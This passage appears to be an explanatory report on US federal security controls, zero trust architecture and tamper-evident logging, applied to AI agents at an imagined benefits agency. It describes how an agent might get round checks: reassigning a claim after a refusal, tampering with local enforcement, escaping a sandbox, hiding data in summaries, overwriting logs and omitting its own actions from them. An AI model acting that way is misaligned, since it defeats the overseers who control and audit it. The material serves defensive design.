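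AC-25 is probably missing because hardly any general-purpose system could meet it. Leaving out AC-24 is harder to justify, since applying a decision to each request is much less demanding. NIST may have thought AC-24 redundant in systems where one component both decides and enforces.

An agency can still add the controls. *AC-25* in SPARTA, a catalog of threats to spacecraft and defenses against them, includes a sample requirement for an onboard reference monitor. NIST's guidance also offers a good argument for adding such controls to systems with AI agents. The baselines do not address insider threats or advanced persistent threats (skilled attackers who stay inside a system for a long time), and an organization that faces either will likely need more controls.

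An agent that reassigns a claim after a refusal behaves a lot like an insider. It has a valid account, knows how the system works, and uses its legitimate permissions to get something it shouldn't have. On that reading, an agency should not treat the moderate baseline as sufficient for a capable agent. But NIST finished the baselines in 2020 without agents in mind, so an agency will add the extra protection only if someone there notices the resemblance and is willing to pay for it.

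### FedRAMP's original design

By 2011 agencies were buying more of their computing from commercial cloud providers, and several agencies might each assess the same service from scratch. That December, OMB set up FedRAMP to end this duplication. The program adapted the SP 800-53 baselines by adding some controls and filling in many of the parameters. Providers implemented these controls, and independent assessors tested them.

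The provider then needed a government sponsor. A single agency could authorize the service for its own use, or a Joint Authorization Board could issue a provisional authorization. The board consisted of the chief information officers of the Department of Defense, the Department of Homeland Security and the General Services Administration (GSA), which ran the program. Other agencies could then review the same evidence and make their own decisions without repeating the tests.

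An assessment covered only what was inside the *authorization boundary*, the line around the hardware, software and connections that the provider submitted for authorization. If a provider's boundary includes the servers that run its model but not a newer feature that lets the model browse the web, an agency can't rely on the assessment to show that the feature is safe.

FedRAMP required the assessors, which it called third-party assessment organizations, to be accredited. The provider chose and paid its assessor, which gave the assessor a commercial reason to be lenient. Accreditation was one check on this, and another was that government reviewers read the assessor's report before anyone authorized the service.

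After authorization, the provider was subject to "continuous monitoring", which in practice meant periodic checks. It scanned its systems for vulnerabilities every month, sent the government an updated list of remaining fixes, and underwent a new independent assessment each year. It had 30 days to fix a high-risk vulnerability and 90 days to fix a moderate one. These scans are good at finding software with known flaws, but they would not normally reveal that an agency had given its agent permission to read too many files.

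Reuse also depended on agencies using FedRAMP. In December 2019 the Government Accountability Office reported that 15 of the 24 large agencies it surveyed had used some cloud services without FedRAMP authorization. OMB had required agencies to use the program but had not closely monitored whether they did.

For its first eleven years, FedRAMP operated under an OMB memorandum. The FedRAMP Authorization Act, which became law in December 2022 as part of the annual defense bill, established the program in statute. It replaced the Joint Authorization Board with a new FedRAMP Board and created the presumption of adequacy for reused assessments. The act did not change agencies' reliance on a provider's documented controls and an assessor's tests of them.

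### Whether documented controls work

Critics have long complained that this approach produces paperwork about controls without showing that the controls work. NIST partly agrees, noting that assessors have traditionally marked each control as passed or failed, although protection usually comes from several controls working together. It concludes that one failed control may do no harm if others make up for it. By the same reasoning, a system could pass every control and still have a gap between them.

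Penetration testing, in which testers try to break into a system, is one way to find such gaps. SP 800-53B selects it only for high-impact systems, but FedRAMP also required it for moderate-impact cloud services.

A system can comply with a written security rule and still be insecure, as an audit of the Interior Department showed. In January 2023 the department's inspector general reported that auditors had cracked the passwords of 21 percent of its active accounts, using equipment that cost less than $15,000. The most commonly reused password was "Password-1234", which met the department's complexity requirements.

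Defenders of the catalog of controls reply that such an assessor would not be doing the job properly, because NIST defines an effective control as one that is implemented correctly, operating as intended and "producing the desired outcome". On this view, the Interior Department needed a better password rule and better testing, and the audit is not an argument against having a catalog.

The defenders can also point to the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency. In November 2014 its inspector general reported that 11 of the 21 systems due for authorization that year were running without a valid authorization. The following year the agency disclosed that intruders had stolen records of background investigations covering about 21.5 million people. The missing authorizations did not by themselves cause the theft, but it would be odd to blame too much compliance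 when the agency had neglected so much of what the rules required.

The process probably catches many basic weaknesses that agencies would otherwise miss, but an agency that completes it may still not know whether its controls would stop an attacker. More penetration testing would help, but as Anderson objected in 1972, a system may pass only because the testers weren't good enough.

Better testing would not solve the problem with AI agents, however, because assessors test a system against the controls the agency selected. If the agency selected only the moderate baseline, assessors could test every control thoroughly, find that all of them work, and have no reason to object to the permission check running inside the agent.

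## 2020 to 2025: zero trust puts the decision outside the system it governs

SP 800-53 lets an agency choose where a permission check runs, but NIST's *Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 800-207, August 2020) recommends running it close to the resource, on a path that no request can avoid. It also recommends putting the components that make the decision on a network that ordinary machines can't reach.

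For years agencies had mostly relied on strong firewalls between their own networks and the internet. Anyone who had logged in on the inside got access to a broad collection of resources, so an attacker with one stolen password could move from machine to machine. NIST describes this "lateral movement" as one of the biggest challenges for federal agencies. Remote staff and cloud services added to the problem because they left no single perimeter to guard. The idea of not trusting users or devices because of their network location predates the term "zero trust". The Defense Department had worked on a design called "black core", an industry group, the Jericho Forum, promoted the idea in 2004, and John Kindervag of the research firm Forrester later coined the term.

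NIST compares the old arrangement to an airport, where passengers go through one checkpoint and everyone in the boarding area is then trusted. It calls this area an implicit trust zone and wants it to be as small as possible, because an enforcement point cannot apply policy beyond its own position. If the benefits agency has one gateway at the edge of its network, it trusts its AI agent with every database inside. Placing a gateway directly in front of the claims database makes the trust zone much smaller.

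### The seven tenets

SP 800-207 defines zero trust by seven tenets. NIST presents them as an ideal and accepts that an organization may not fully implement all of them.

1. Every data source and computing service counts as a resource. For the benefits agency, that includes the reporting copy of a database as well as the original.
2. The organization secures all communication, and a request from inside its own network must meet the same requirements as one from anywhere else.
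3. The organization grants access to one resource for one session, with the least privilege the task needs. Access to one resource doesn't carry over to another.
4. A dynamic policy determines access. It can use the time, the state of the device and the subject's past behavior, as well as fixed permissions.
5. The organization monitors the condition of all its devices and software, and may refuse connections from a machine with known flaws.
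6. Authentication and authorization come before access, and the organization keeps re-evaluating trust while the session lasts.
7. The organization collects as much information as it can about its devices, network traffic and access requests, and uses it to improve its policy.

The third tenet is looser than NIST's definition of zero trust. The definition refers to "per-request access decisions", but the tenet grants access per session and allows trust to have been evaluated only "sometime recently". The difference matters little for a caseworker who opens a dozen files a day, but an AI agent might make hundreds of requests in one session. If the agency treats the whole claims database as the resource, a single approval could cover every file in it, whereas if each file is a resource, the agent needs a new approval for each one. NIST's general preference for fine-grained rules favors the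 second reading, but SP 800-207 doesn't require it, so an agency could describe either design as zero trust.

### Decision, enforcement and the two planes

SP 800-207 divides the policy decision point (PDP) into two parts. The *policy engine* decides whether to grant, deny or revoke access, and logs the decision. The *policy administrator* carries out the decision by creating any credential the session needs and signaling the policy enforcement point (PEP) to open or close the connection. The PEP opens, monitors and closes the connection between the subject and the resource.

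Separating the policy engine from the policy administrator helps identify what could go wrong, because an attacker who controls the administrator can open connections that the engine never approved. Some products combine the two, and an analyst at KuppingerCole, a firm that specializes in identity and access management, objected that separating them adds no value and can cause confusion.

These components communicate on a *control plane*, while files, messages and other working data travel on a separate *data plane*. Ordinary machines and resources have no direct access to the control plane. The PEP must connect to both planes and is the only component that contacts the policy administrator during normal work. An AI agent can therefore ask the gateway for a file but has no route for sending instructions to the policy administrator.

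This design meets much of Anderson's definition of a reference monitor. If subjects can reach a resource only through a PEP, the check is always invoked, and the separate control plane helps make it tamper-proof. SP 800-207 has no equivalent of his third requirement, that the mechanism be small enough to verify. The policy engine may depend on device inventories, identity records, activity logs and outside warnings about new attacks, and nobody could analyze all of that completely.

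As in RFC 2753, giving the parts separate names doesn't guarantee that enforcement is separate. NIST describes logical components, so an agency could still run the policy engine and the AI agent on the same server.

### How the policy engine decides

The policy engine reaches its decision through what NIST calls a trust algorithm, which uses five main kinds of information:

- the request, including details of the software that sent it
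- a database of subjects and their privileges
- a database of the organization's machines, for comparison with the current state of the machine making the request
- the resource's own requirements, such as a second login factor
- intelligence about current threats, which usually comes from an outside service

NIST distinguishes algorithms that apply a set of conditions from those that compute a score. In their simplest forms, with c for a condition, v for the value of an input and w for its weight, they look like this:

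criteria-based: grant access ⇔ c₁ and c₂ and … and cₙ

score-based: grant access ⇔ w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₙvₙ > threshold

The choice of algorithm can change the access decision. Suppose the benefits agency gives the agent's identity a weight of 0.4, the condition of its server 0.3 and the claim's assignment 0.3, and sets the threshold at 0.65. An agent with a valid identity on a healthy server scores 0.7 and gets the file, even if the claim belongs to another caseworker. A criteria-based algorithm would deny access because one condition fails.

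Algorithms also differ in whether they use the subject's history. A *singular* algorithm evaluates each request by itself, which is faster but can miss an attack that stays within the subject's permitted role. A *contextual* algorithm also uses the subject's recent activity. In NIST's example, a human resources employee normally opens 20 to 30 records a day, and a contextual algorithm might send an alert if that number suddenly passed 100.

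NIST favors contextual, score-based algorithms because they adapt faster than rules administrators change by hand. This makes sense for detecting a stolen password. For a rule that should have no exceptions, such as the one on claim assignments, a hard condition is safer, and an agency can combine the two. Normal behavior is also harder to define for an AI agent. Its workload might jump from 20 files to 500 because a new batch of claims arrived, and an agent that has read too many files since its first day would look normal.

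### How far the enforcement point stands from the agent

SP 800-207 describes four ways to deploy these components. One uses a "device agent", a small connection program on a laptop or server, not an AI agent.

| Model | Where enforcement takes place | Separation from an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Device agent and gateway | Partly on the requesting machine and partly at the resource | Weak on the machine, strong at the gateway |
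| Enclave | At the edge of a group of resources | Strong if the AI agent runs outside the enclave, none if it runs inside |
| Portal | At a single gateway, with nothing installed on the requesting machine | Strong |
| Application sandbox | At a gateway that accepts requests only from approved programs in isolated compartments | Strong at the gateway, but untested at the compartment wall |

The separation ratings are an inference from the designs, since NIST compares the models mainly on cost and convenience.

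In the first model, an AI agent that gained administrator rights on its own machine could alter the device agent and misreport the machine's condition. Its connections would still have to go through the gateway, which allows only those the policy administrator has configured. The gateway therefore provides most of the protection.

The enclave model suits old databases that can't work with individual gateways. But one gateway protects the whole group, so subjects may be able to see resources they have no right to use. An agency can also defeat this model by accident. If it installs the AI agent in the same data center as the claims database to make the agent faster, both may end up behind the gateway, with no check between them.

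With a portal, no part of the enforcement mechanism is on the AI agent's machine, so the agent can't tamper with it locally. But the agency learns less about that machine because it can examine it only when the machine connects. Attackers can also find the portal and try to overload it.

NIST's sandbox protects an approved program from a machine that malware may have infected. An agency that sandboxes an AI agent usually wants to protect the machine and the network from the agent instead. A sandbox that keeps malware out may not contain a capable agent, so the agency should test whether the agent can escape.

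For an AI agent whose behavior the agency can't fully predict, a portal or a gateway directly in front of each resource is probably the best choice.

### Two requests, step by step

Suppose the benefits agency runs its AI agent on its own server, with one gateway in front of the claims database and another in front of outgoing mail. A caseworker asks the agent to summarize a claimant's medical evidence and send the summary to an outside doctor reviewing the claim. Reading the claimant's file takes five steps.

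1. **The agent sends a request to the database gateway.** The gateway receives the agent's credential, the caseworker's identity, the file number and some information about the server. It records the request, holds it and forwards the details to the policy administrator over the control plane.
2. **The policy administrator passes the request to the policy engine.** It makes no judgment of its own at this stage.
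3. **The policy engine decides.** It looks up the agent's privileges, the claim's assignment, the state of the server, the requirements for medical files, current threat warnings and the agent's recent requests. It approves this request and logs the decision. A careful agency would also log the facts behind the decision, since the claim might have a different assignment by the time anyone investigates.
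4. **The policy administrator sets up the connection.** It creates a credential for this session and configures the gateway to accept it. Its own record should show what it told the gateway to do.
5. **The gateway opens the connection.** The file crosses the data plane to the agent, and neither the engine nor the administrator ever receives its contents. The gateway records when the connection opened and closed. It ends the connection when the work is complete, when time runs out or when the policy administrator withdraws approval.

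Once the agent has the text, the database gateway no longer controls it. If the agency rents its model, sending the text to the provider is a separate request that needs its own enforcement point.

When the summary is ready, the agent asks the mail gateway to send it. Permission to read the file doesn't cover sending the summary, so the process starts again. The mail gateway receives the agent's credential, the doctor's address and the message. The policy engine can check that the doctor is an approved reviewer for this claim. But the address doesn't show whether the summary contains more than the doctor needs, so the agency must have the mail gateway inspect the text or have a person read it. NIST warns that inspection isn't always possible, because encryption may hide much of an organization's traffic from its monitoring tools and leave only details such as source and destination visible.

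A singular trust algorithm would treat the message as an ordinary email to an approved doctor. A contextual algorithm could take into account that the agent opened a medical file two minutes earlier. It could then apply the kind of rule that Schneider proved a monitor can enforce, such as a ban on all outside messages after the agent reads a medical file, except those to that claim's reviewer.

At the end, the logs contain two approved requests, one file number and one address. If a prompt injection had added the claimant's bank details to the summary, the agency would find out only if the mail gateway had kept a copy of the message or the doctor reported it.

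### The weaknesses NIST lists

The first threat SP 800-207 describes is subversion of the decision process. An administrator who can configure the policy engine might change its rules without approval or make a mistake, and every PEP would then enforce the wrong policy. NIST recommends monitoring the policy engine and policy administrator components, and logging and auditing all changes to their configuration. These measures may reveal a bad rule, but they don't stop anyone from adding it.

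The design also gives attackers a new way to stop an agency from working. No resource can communicate without approval, so flooding the decision point or the gateways with traffic can stop all communication. An outage at a cloud provider could have the same effect. NIST suggests running enforcement in a well-protected cloud or duplicating it in several places, but says this only reduces the risk. The agency also has to decide what its gateways do when they can't reach the policy engine. Claimants may not get paid if the gateways block every request, but allowing every request would let an attacker switch off the protection by causing an outage.

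Stolen credentials and insiders remain a problem because a valid account can still reach whatever the policy allows. Zero trust should stop such an account from reaching other resources, and a contextual algorithm may notice unusual requests. But NIST expects attackers to target accounts that already have access to what they want, so an AI agent with permission to read every claim would be an obvious target. The stored policies and network records can also show an attacker which accounts are worth the effort, so NIST says they should have the strictest access rules.

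AI and other "non-person entities" can help administer the security system, but in 2020 NIST described how they should prove their identity as an open issue. A software agent might need only an API key, essentially a long password for programs, while a human administrator would also need a second factor. An attacker who stole the key could impersonate the agent. Even without the key, an attacker who could communicate with the agent might trick it into granting access. This is Hardy's confused deputy problem, but here the deputy has power over the access rules. Automated tools can also mistake harmless activity for an attack or miss a real one.

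That warning is about AI that controls access. SP 800-207 also covers AI that requests access, because NIST's definition of a subject includes applications and other non-human entities. The document's examples of suspicious behavior are mostly about people, such as an accountant who logs in from a strange place in the middle of the night, but an AI agent may routinely work all night.

### Civilian agencies get a deadline

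NIST wrote SP 800-207 as guidance, and zero trust became compulsory for federal agencies only after the SolarWinds breach. The intruders entered federal networks through a tampered software update, which perimeter firewalls let through as legitimate traffic. President Biden responded with Executive Order 14028 in May 2021. To carry it out, OMB issued Memorandum M-22-09, which directed agencies to meet specific zero trust goals by the end of fiscal year 2024.

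Agencies then had to implement zero trust. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) warned lawmakers that the necessary products didn't always work together and that older organizations would find the change particularly difficult, according to GovForum's *GAO Highlights Interoperability Challenges With Zero Trust*.

NIST's SP 800-207A, *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), covers applications made up of many small services spread across several clouds. A service's network address reveals little about what the service is, so the guide bases policy on the identities of services and users. It relies on gateways and "sidecar proxies", small programs that run beside each service and handle its traffic. The same policy can then apply wherever a service runs. A sidecar allows very fine control, but it usually shares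 a machine with the service it controls. If that service were an AI agent that might attack its own restrictions, the agency would want a second check at the resource.

*Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture* (SP 1800-35; Borchert, Howell and colleagues, 2025) addresses the problem of incompatible products. NIST worked with 24 technology companies, including Microsoft, Google Cloud and Cisco, to build 19 example systems in a laboratory from commercial products. The teams demonstrated tasks such as employee access, guest access and communication between services. The last of these is the closest to an AI agent requesting a file. The guide is voluntary, and agencies can copy its configurations. It is good evidence that these products can work together, but weaker evidence that they would withstand an attack, because the companies supplied the products and the demonstrations mainly showed expected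 uses.

Two years after the deadline, most large civilian agencies still had gaps in their plans. GAO's November 2026 report, *Cybersecurity*, examined 22 such agencies and found that only five had fully addressed selected OMB and NIST guidance as of August. Bracken (2026), in *Just 5 agencies have fully adopted federal zero-trust measures, GAO finds*, named them as the Social Security Administration, the General Services Administration, and the departments of Labor, Transportation and Veterans Affairs. That headline is broader than GAO's finding, because the audit assessed the agencies' written plans and not how well their systems kept intruders out.

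The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the Homeland Security agency that helps protect civilian networks, gave a more positive account the next day. MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) quotes CISA's deputy associate director, Greg Bird, as saying that by September 90 percent of the large agencies had started on zero trust and were making good progress toward an "optimal level of deployment". Both accounts can be true, because an agency can install many zero trust tools without a complete plan. Bird wanted agencies to stop counting tools and start showing that the tools reduced risk.

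GAO found that some plans did not fully identify the actors and assets on the agency's systems, a gap that matters especially for AI agents. A policy engine can't apply the right rule to a subject it can't identify, and an agency without a reliable list of its existing accounts will struggle to keep track of AI agents that staff can create in minutes.

### The Pentagon's 2027 deadline

The Department of Defense (DOD), which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, adopted its own zero trust strategy in 2022. The strategy set out 45 capabilities, which DOD divided between a basic "target" level and an "advanced" level. DOD broke these down into 152 activities, 91 of them for the target level, according to MeriTalk's *NSA Unveils Zero Trust Implementation Guidance*. The Department of the Air Force's *Office of the Chief Information Officer Conducts Zero Trust Update Deep Dive*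 gives September 30, 2027, the last day of fiscal year 2027, as the deadline for the target-level activities. The advanced level is due by fiscal year 2032.

For a while the Defense Department hoped to finish early, and DefenseScoop's *DOD aiming to accelerate zero trust adoption schedule* (2024) reported that officials had orders to go significantly faster. But in February 2025 the department's zero trust office put progress at 14 percent of the target activities across 58 components.

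Later figures measure other things, so they can't show how much of the remaining 86 percent the department has completed. Bird said that 20 of 24 major defense IT programs had begun adopting zero trust as of 2025. MeriTalk's *DISA Prepares New ICAM, Thunderdome Procurement Opportunities* reported in June 2026 that the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs much of the military's shared computing, had deployed its zero trust program at more than 500 sites. Brian Hermann, DISA's acquisition executive for cyber, said it was difficult to apply one approach to identity across thousands of applications of different ages.

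Identity may be the hardest part to finish on time. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that in November 2026, less than eleven months before the deadline, DISA was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide identity system. DISA called such a system the critical first layer of the department's zero trust architecture. The department already has identity services, and it may well complete the 91 activities on paper. But NIST advised organizations to have strong identity management in place before moving further toward zero trust, and the department seems to be doing much of both at once.

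The reported breach of the Air Force's Cloud One platform shows why the activity count is a limited measure. Cloud One hosts personnel, logistics and maintenance applications, and UA.News' *Reported breach of Cloud One draws attention to zero trust* notes that it uses a zero trust architecture. TechRadar's *US Air Force cloud computing platform reportedly hacked in worrying cyberattack* (2026) reports that technicians discovered the intrusion during upgrade work in October 2026. It cites a Reuters report, based on unnamed sources, that attackers had used a software flaw to get into a "control plane", which one source compared to a universal remote.

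If the reports are accurate, the breach resembles the first weakness on NIST's list, in which attackers take over the components that control access instead of bypassing them. The resemblance may be superficial, since cloud engineers also use "control plane" for the tools that manage servers, and the public accounts do not make clear which kind the intruders reached. The department hasn't officially confirmed the breach. STL.News' *Air Force Cloud Breach Raises U.S. Security Concerns* (2026) relays an Associated Press source who said that classified and mission-essential systems were unaffected. Kindervag responded to the reports by saying that zero trust is a strategy and not a list of requirements to complete once.

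### Guards between classified networks

A zero trust gateway mainly controls which subjects can connect to which resources. The military and intelligence agencies also use a stricter device, the cross-domain guard, to move information between networks with different classifications. For example, an analyst on a secret network might need to send a weather report to an unclassified one without including anything secret.

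The guard sits between the two networks and is the only permitted route for that kind of transfer. It receives the file from one network, ends the connection there, examines the contents, and sends an approved version to the other. The checks typically cover the file's classification label, its format, forbidden words, and hidden material such as comments or embedded programs. Some guards rebuild the file from its approved parts instead of forwarding the original. If the automated checks are inconclusive, the guard can hold the file for a human reviewer. For one-way transfers, an agency can add a data diode, hardware that physically cannot carry a signal the other way.

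The National Security Agency's design principles for these products require filters that are redundant, always invoked, independent of one another and impossible to bypass, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one filter should still face another without that flaw. This design is closer to Anderson's standard than an ordinary gateway is, but it is slow and expensive and works best with simple, predictable formats.

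The benefits agency could apply the idea to its outgoing mail by replacing the free-text summary with a form on which the agent selects one of eight codes. If we ignore the timing of messages, each form could carry at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of hidden information. A nine-digit identity number contains about 30 bits, so the agent would need ten forms to leak one. A limit of one form per claim would prevent it from leaking the full number for that claim.

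A one-page summary has room for the same number many times over. But the doctor probably needs the summary, and eight codes would be of little use to her. The agency could have a person read each summary before it leaves, as operators of guards do with difficult files. The reviewer would need to compare it with the medical file, which would use up some of the time the agent was supposed to save.

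## 2021 to 2026: forensic logs and how tampering is made visible

The SolarWinds breach led the government to make zero trust compulsory and to change its logging rules. The tampered software updates went out from March 2020, and nobody discovered them until December. By then, an agency that kept only 90 days of logs would have lost its record of how the intruders first got in.

In August 2021 OMB responded with Memorandum M-21-31, *Improving the Federal Government's Investigative and Remediation Capabilities Related to Cybersecurity Incidents* (Young, 2021), which rated agencies' logging on four tiers. An agency at EL0 met the most critical requirements only partly or not at all. An agency at EL1 met all of the most critical requirements, one at EL2 also met those of intermediate importance, and one at EL3 met all the requirements. Agencies had one year to reach EL1, 18 months to reach EL2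 and two years to reach EL3.

The required logs covered logins, operating systems, network devices and cloud services, among other sources. Where applicable, each entry needed an accurate timestamp, the type of event, the device, the session and the network addresses at both ends, and sometimes the user's name and the command. Agencies had to keep most logs for 30 months, according to Splunk's *M-26-14*, a guide from a company that sells log software. They had to keep packet captures, which are copies of network traffic, for only 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) pointed out that an agency was unlikely to notice a breach within that time, so the captures weren't always worth their cost.

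M-21-31's requirements for EL1, the first tier above failure, also covered tampering. Agencies had to protect logs cryptographically, check them for changes periodically and whenever someone opened them, and copy them promptly to a central server or to write-once media. If logging stopped unexpectedly, the people monitoring it had to receive an alert almost immediately. The alert matters because an intruder who can't alter old entries may still be able to stop the system from writing new ones.

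In December 2023 GAO reported that only three of 23 agencies had reached EL3 by that August's deadline, while three were at EL1 and 17 were still at EL0. The three that reached EL3 were the Small Business Administration, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Agriculture (Government Executive, 2023). The others blamed a lack of staff, technical difficulties and poor sharing of threat information. The figures may make their logging look worse than it was, since one lagging component could hold a whole agency at EL0, but they gave no assurance that those 17 agencies were protecting their logs properly.

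### The rule that replaced it

OMB rescinded M-21-31 on May 22, 2026, with Memorandum M-26-14, *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (Vought, 2026). It explained that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use had been neither feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies. The new memo does not apply to national security systems or to certain defense and intelligence systems.

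Under M-26-14, agencies must keep each log immediately searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. A nine-month intrusion like SolarWinds would still fit inside that year, but with only about three months to spare. The logs must let an investigator determine which identity performed an operation, which data it read, changed or destroyed, whether anyone's privileges changed, and how much data an incident affected.

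M-26-14 is inconsistent about how long logs must stay searchable. Its minimum requirements specify six months, but its maturity model requires only three months at Level 3, the highest level with a deadline. The memo also does not require agencies to hash their logs regularly until Level 3, whereas M-21-31 required cryptographic hash checks at the first tier above failure.

The deadlines could not start until CISA published a technical guide, the Logging Reference Architecture. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, dates the guide's publication to August 20, 2026. Agencies therefore had until November 18 to submit their plans. They must reach Level 1 by December 18, 2026, Level 2 by February 16, 2027, and Level 3 by July 6, 2027. The old memo lapsed immediately, so for almost seven months no OMB deadline required an agency to be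 at any particular level. An analyst quoted by CyberScoop raised this concern when the new memo came out.

### What the audit controls require

The gap was smaller than it sounds, because SP 800-53's Audit and Accountability (AU) family covers logging and applied throughout. SP 800-53B assigns its controls to the baselines as follows.

| Control | Low | Moderate | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| AU-2 Event logging | Yes | Yes | Yes |
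| AU-3 Content of audit records | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AU-3(1) Additional audit information | No | Yes | Yes |
| AU-5 Response to logging failures | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AU-6 Review, analysis and reporting | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AU-9 Protection of audit information | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AU-9(2) Storage on a separate system | No | No | Yes |
| AU-9(3) Cryptographic protection | No | No | Yes |
| AU-9(4) Access by few privileged users | No | Yes | Yes |
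| AU-9(5) Dual authorization | No | No | No |
| AU-10 Non-repudiation | No | No | Yes |
| AU-11 Record retention | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AU-12 Record generation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under AU-2, the agency chooses which events to log and explains why they would be enough for a later investigation. AU-12 requires the system to produce those records. AU-3 specifies what each one contains: the type of event, when and where it happened, its source, its outcome, and the people or processes involved. At the moderate level, AU-3(1) leaves it to the agency to identify any further contents.

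AU-5 requires an alert when logging fails, plus any further action the agency selects, such as shutting the system down or overwriting the oldest entries. Overwriting is a poor choice for a system with an AI agent, because the agent could fill the log with thousands of harmless requests and overwrite the records of its earlier actions. AU-6 requires people to review the logs regularly, and AU-11 requires the agency to keep them for a period it sets, which must now meet the minimum in M-26-14.

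AU-9 protects logs and logging tools from unauthorized access, changes and deletion. The base control doesn't specify how, so most of the protection comes from its enhancements. AU-9(2) puts copies on a physically separate system, and AU-9(3) uses cryptography to detect changes. AU-9(4) lets only a small group of administrators manage logging. AU-9(5) requires two people to approve the deletion or movement of chosen records. This would stop one corrupt administrator from destroying evidence, but no baseline includes AU-9(5).

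AU-10 requires evidence strong enough that a person, or a process acting for that person, cannot credibly deny having taken an action. Systems usually provide this with a digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce. This evidence is weaker if the benefits agency's AI agent signs requests with a caseworker's key. The signature can show that the key was used, but the caseworker can truthfully say that she never asked for the file.

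The benefits system is rated moderate, so by default its log can be on the same server as the agent, with no cryptographic protection. The moderate baseline also lets the agency put the permission check inside the agent's software, so the system can have both gaps at once. M-26-14 should bring regular hashing of logs by July 2027, but it allows decentralized storage as long as the agency's security center can readily use the logs.

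### Hash chains

Most cryptographic protection for logs starts with a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. SHA-256, a NIST standard, produces a 256-bit (32-byte) hash. The same data always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a very different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two different pieces of data with the same SHA-256 hash.

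Hashing each record separately would not be enough, because someone who deletes a record could delete its hash as well. A hash chain solves this by including the previous hash in each new one. With r for a record, H for the hash function and ‖ for joining two pieces of data, the chain is:

h₁ = H(r₁)

h₂ = H(h₁ ‖ r₂)

h₃ = H(h₂ ‖ r₃)

and so on, up to hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁ ‖ rₙ)

Suppose r₂ shows that the agent reassigned a claim and r₃ shows that it then read the file. If someone edits r₂, it no longer matches h₂. Correcting h₂ makes h₃ wrong, correcting h₃ makes h₄ wrong, and so on to the end of the log. Deleting or reordering records has the same effect.

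But the formula isn't secret, so anyone who can write to the whole log can edit r₂ and recalculate every hash after it to produce a valid chain. To catch this, somebody else must hold a copy of the latest hash, called a checkpoint. If the agency's inspector general receives one every hour, a rewritten chain will no longer produce the hash in the inspector general's files. A checkpoint protects only earlier records, so whoever controls the log still has up to an hour to alter or remove the newest entries.

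The logging software can shorten that window by authenticating each record with a secret key. After each record it replaces the key with the key's own hash and erases the old one:

kᵢ₊₁ = H(kᵢ)

An intruder who takes over the machine at noon gets the noon key but can't work backward to the morning's keys, so he can't forge the morning's records. An auditor who kept the first key can recompute all the later ones. This protection fails if the agent's software had access to the keys from the start, which is a good reason to run the log as a separate service.

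### Merkle trees

A hash chain is inconvenient when an auditor wants to check only one record. To connect the first of a million records to the latest checkpoint, the auditor needs all the later records too. In the benefits case, investigating one claimant's file would expose the records of many others.

A Merkle tree avoids this by arranging the hashes in pairs. With four records it works as follows.

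1. Hash each record: a = H(r₁), b = H(r₂), c = H(r₃), d = H(r₄).
2. Join neighboring hashes and hash each pair: e = H(a ‖ b), f = H(c ‖ d).
3. Repeat until one hash is left, called the root: root = H(e ‖ f).

The auditor keeps the root as a checkpoint. To prove that r₃ is in the log, the operator supplies r₃ and the hashes d and e. The auditor hashes r₃ to get c, combines c with d to get f, combines e with f, and compares the result with the saved root. If they match, r₃ is in the log exactly as shown. The auditor does not need to see the other three records.

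Each level of the tree adds one hash to the proof. A log of 1,048,576 records has 20 levels, because 1,048,576 = 2²⁰, so the proof takes 20 hashes. With SHA-256 that comes to

20 × 32 bytes = 640 bytes

besides the record itself and its position in the log. Doubling the log to more than two million records would add only 32 bytes. To check the oldest record in a simple chain of 1,048,576, the auditor would need the other 1,048,575.

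A tree also allows a quick check that the operator has only added records and not changed old ones. If the log grows from four records to eight, the old root becomes the left half of the new tree:

new root = H(old root ‖ g)

Here g is the combined hash of the four new records. An auditor who saved the old root needs only g to confirm that the first four records are unchanged. For logs of other sizes, the auditor needs a few more hashes. Auditors should also compare roots with one another, since a dishonest operator could maintain two trees and show them to different auditors.

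### Events that never reach the log

Nobody can alter a *tamper-proof* log. A *tamper-evident* log makes alterations detectable but doesn't necessarily prevent them, and can be built using hash chains or Merkle trees with outside checkpoints. Write-once storage comes closer to tamper-proof, although somebody could still destroy the device. A *complete* log has an entry for every event it is supposed to cover. Cryptography can't ensure completeness, because a hash covers only what the software wrote down.

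Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves the point with two imagined histories. In the first, an agent sends emails a and b, both with permission. In the second, it also sends email c without permission and leaves it out of its log. The log is the same in both:

log₁ = log₂ = {a, b}

Any rule based only on this log must give the same verdict for both histories. The agent followed the policy in the first and violated it in the second, so a verdict of either compliance or violation would be wrong for one of them. The only correct result is "undecidable". Signatures, hash chains and checkpoints don't help, because they are also the same in both histories.

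Dai and colleagues tested this in a 2026 preprint that Zhao cites. They inserted 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The test was small, and its result was largely predictable because a hash chain protects false entries just as it protects true ones, but it is still useful evidence against vendors who offer a signed log as a full audit trail.

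The remedy is a second record that the agent does not write. Let A be the set of actions in the agent's log and G the set in the gateway's log. An auditor should look at both differences:

G − A: actions that went through the gateway but are missing from the agent's log

A − G: actions that the agent logged but the gateway never saw

An entry in the first set suggests that the agent, or someone using its account, acted without leaving a record. An entry in the second might be an invented action, a request that failed before it reached the gateway, or a sign that the agent found another route to the data. The method can miss this last case. If the benefits agent read the reporting copy of the database, which has no gateway, and did not log the read, the two logs would match because the read would be missing from both.

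The second record must also be outside the control of whoever runs the agent, because two logs that one administrator can edit are hardly better than one.

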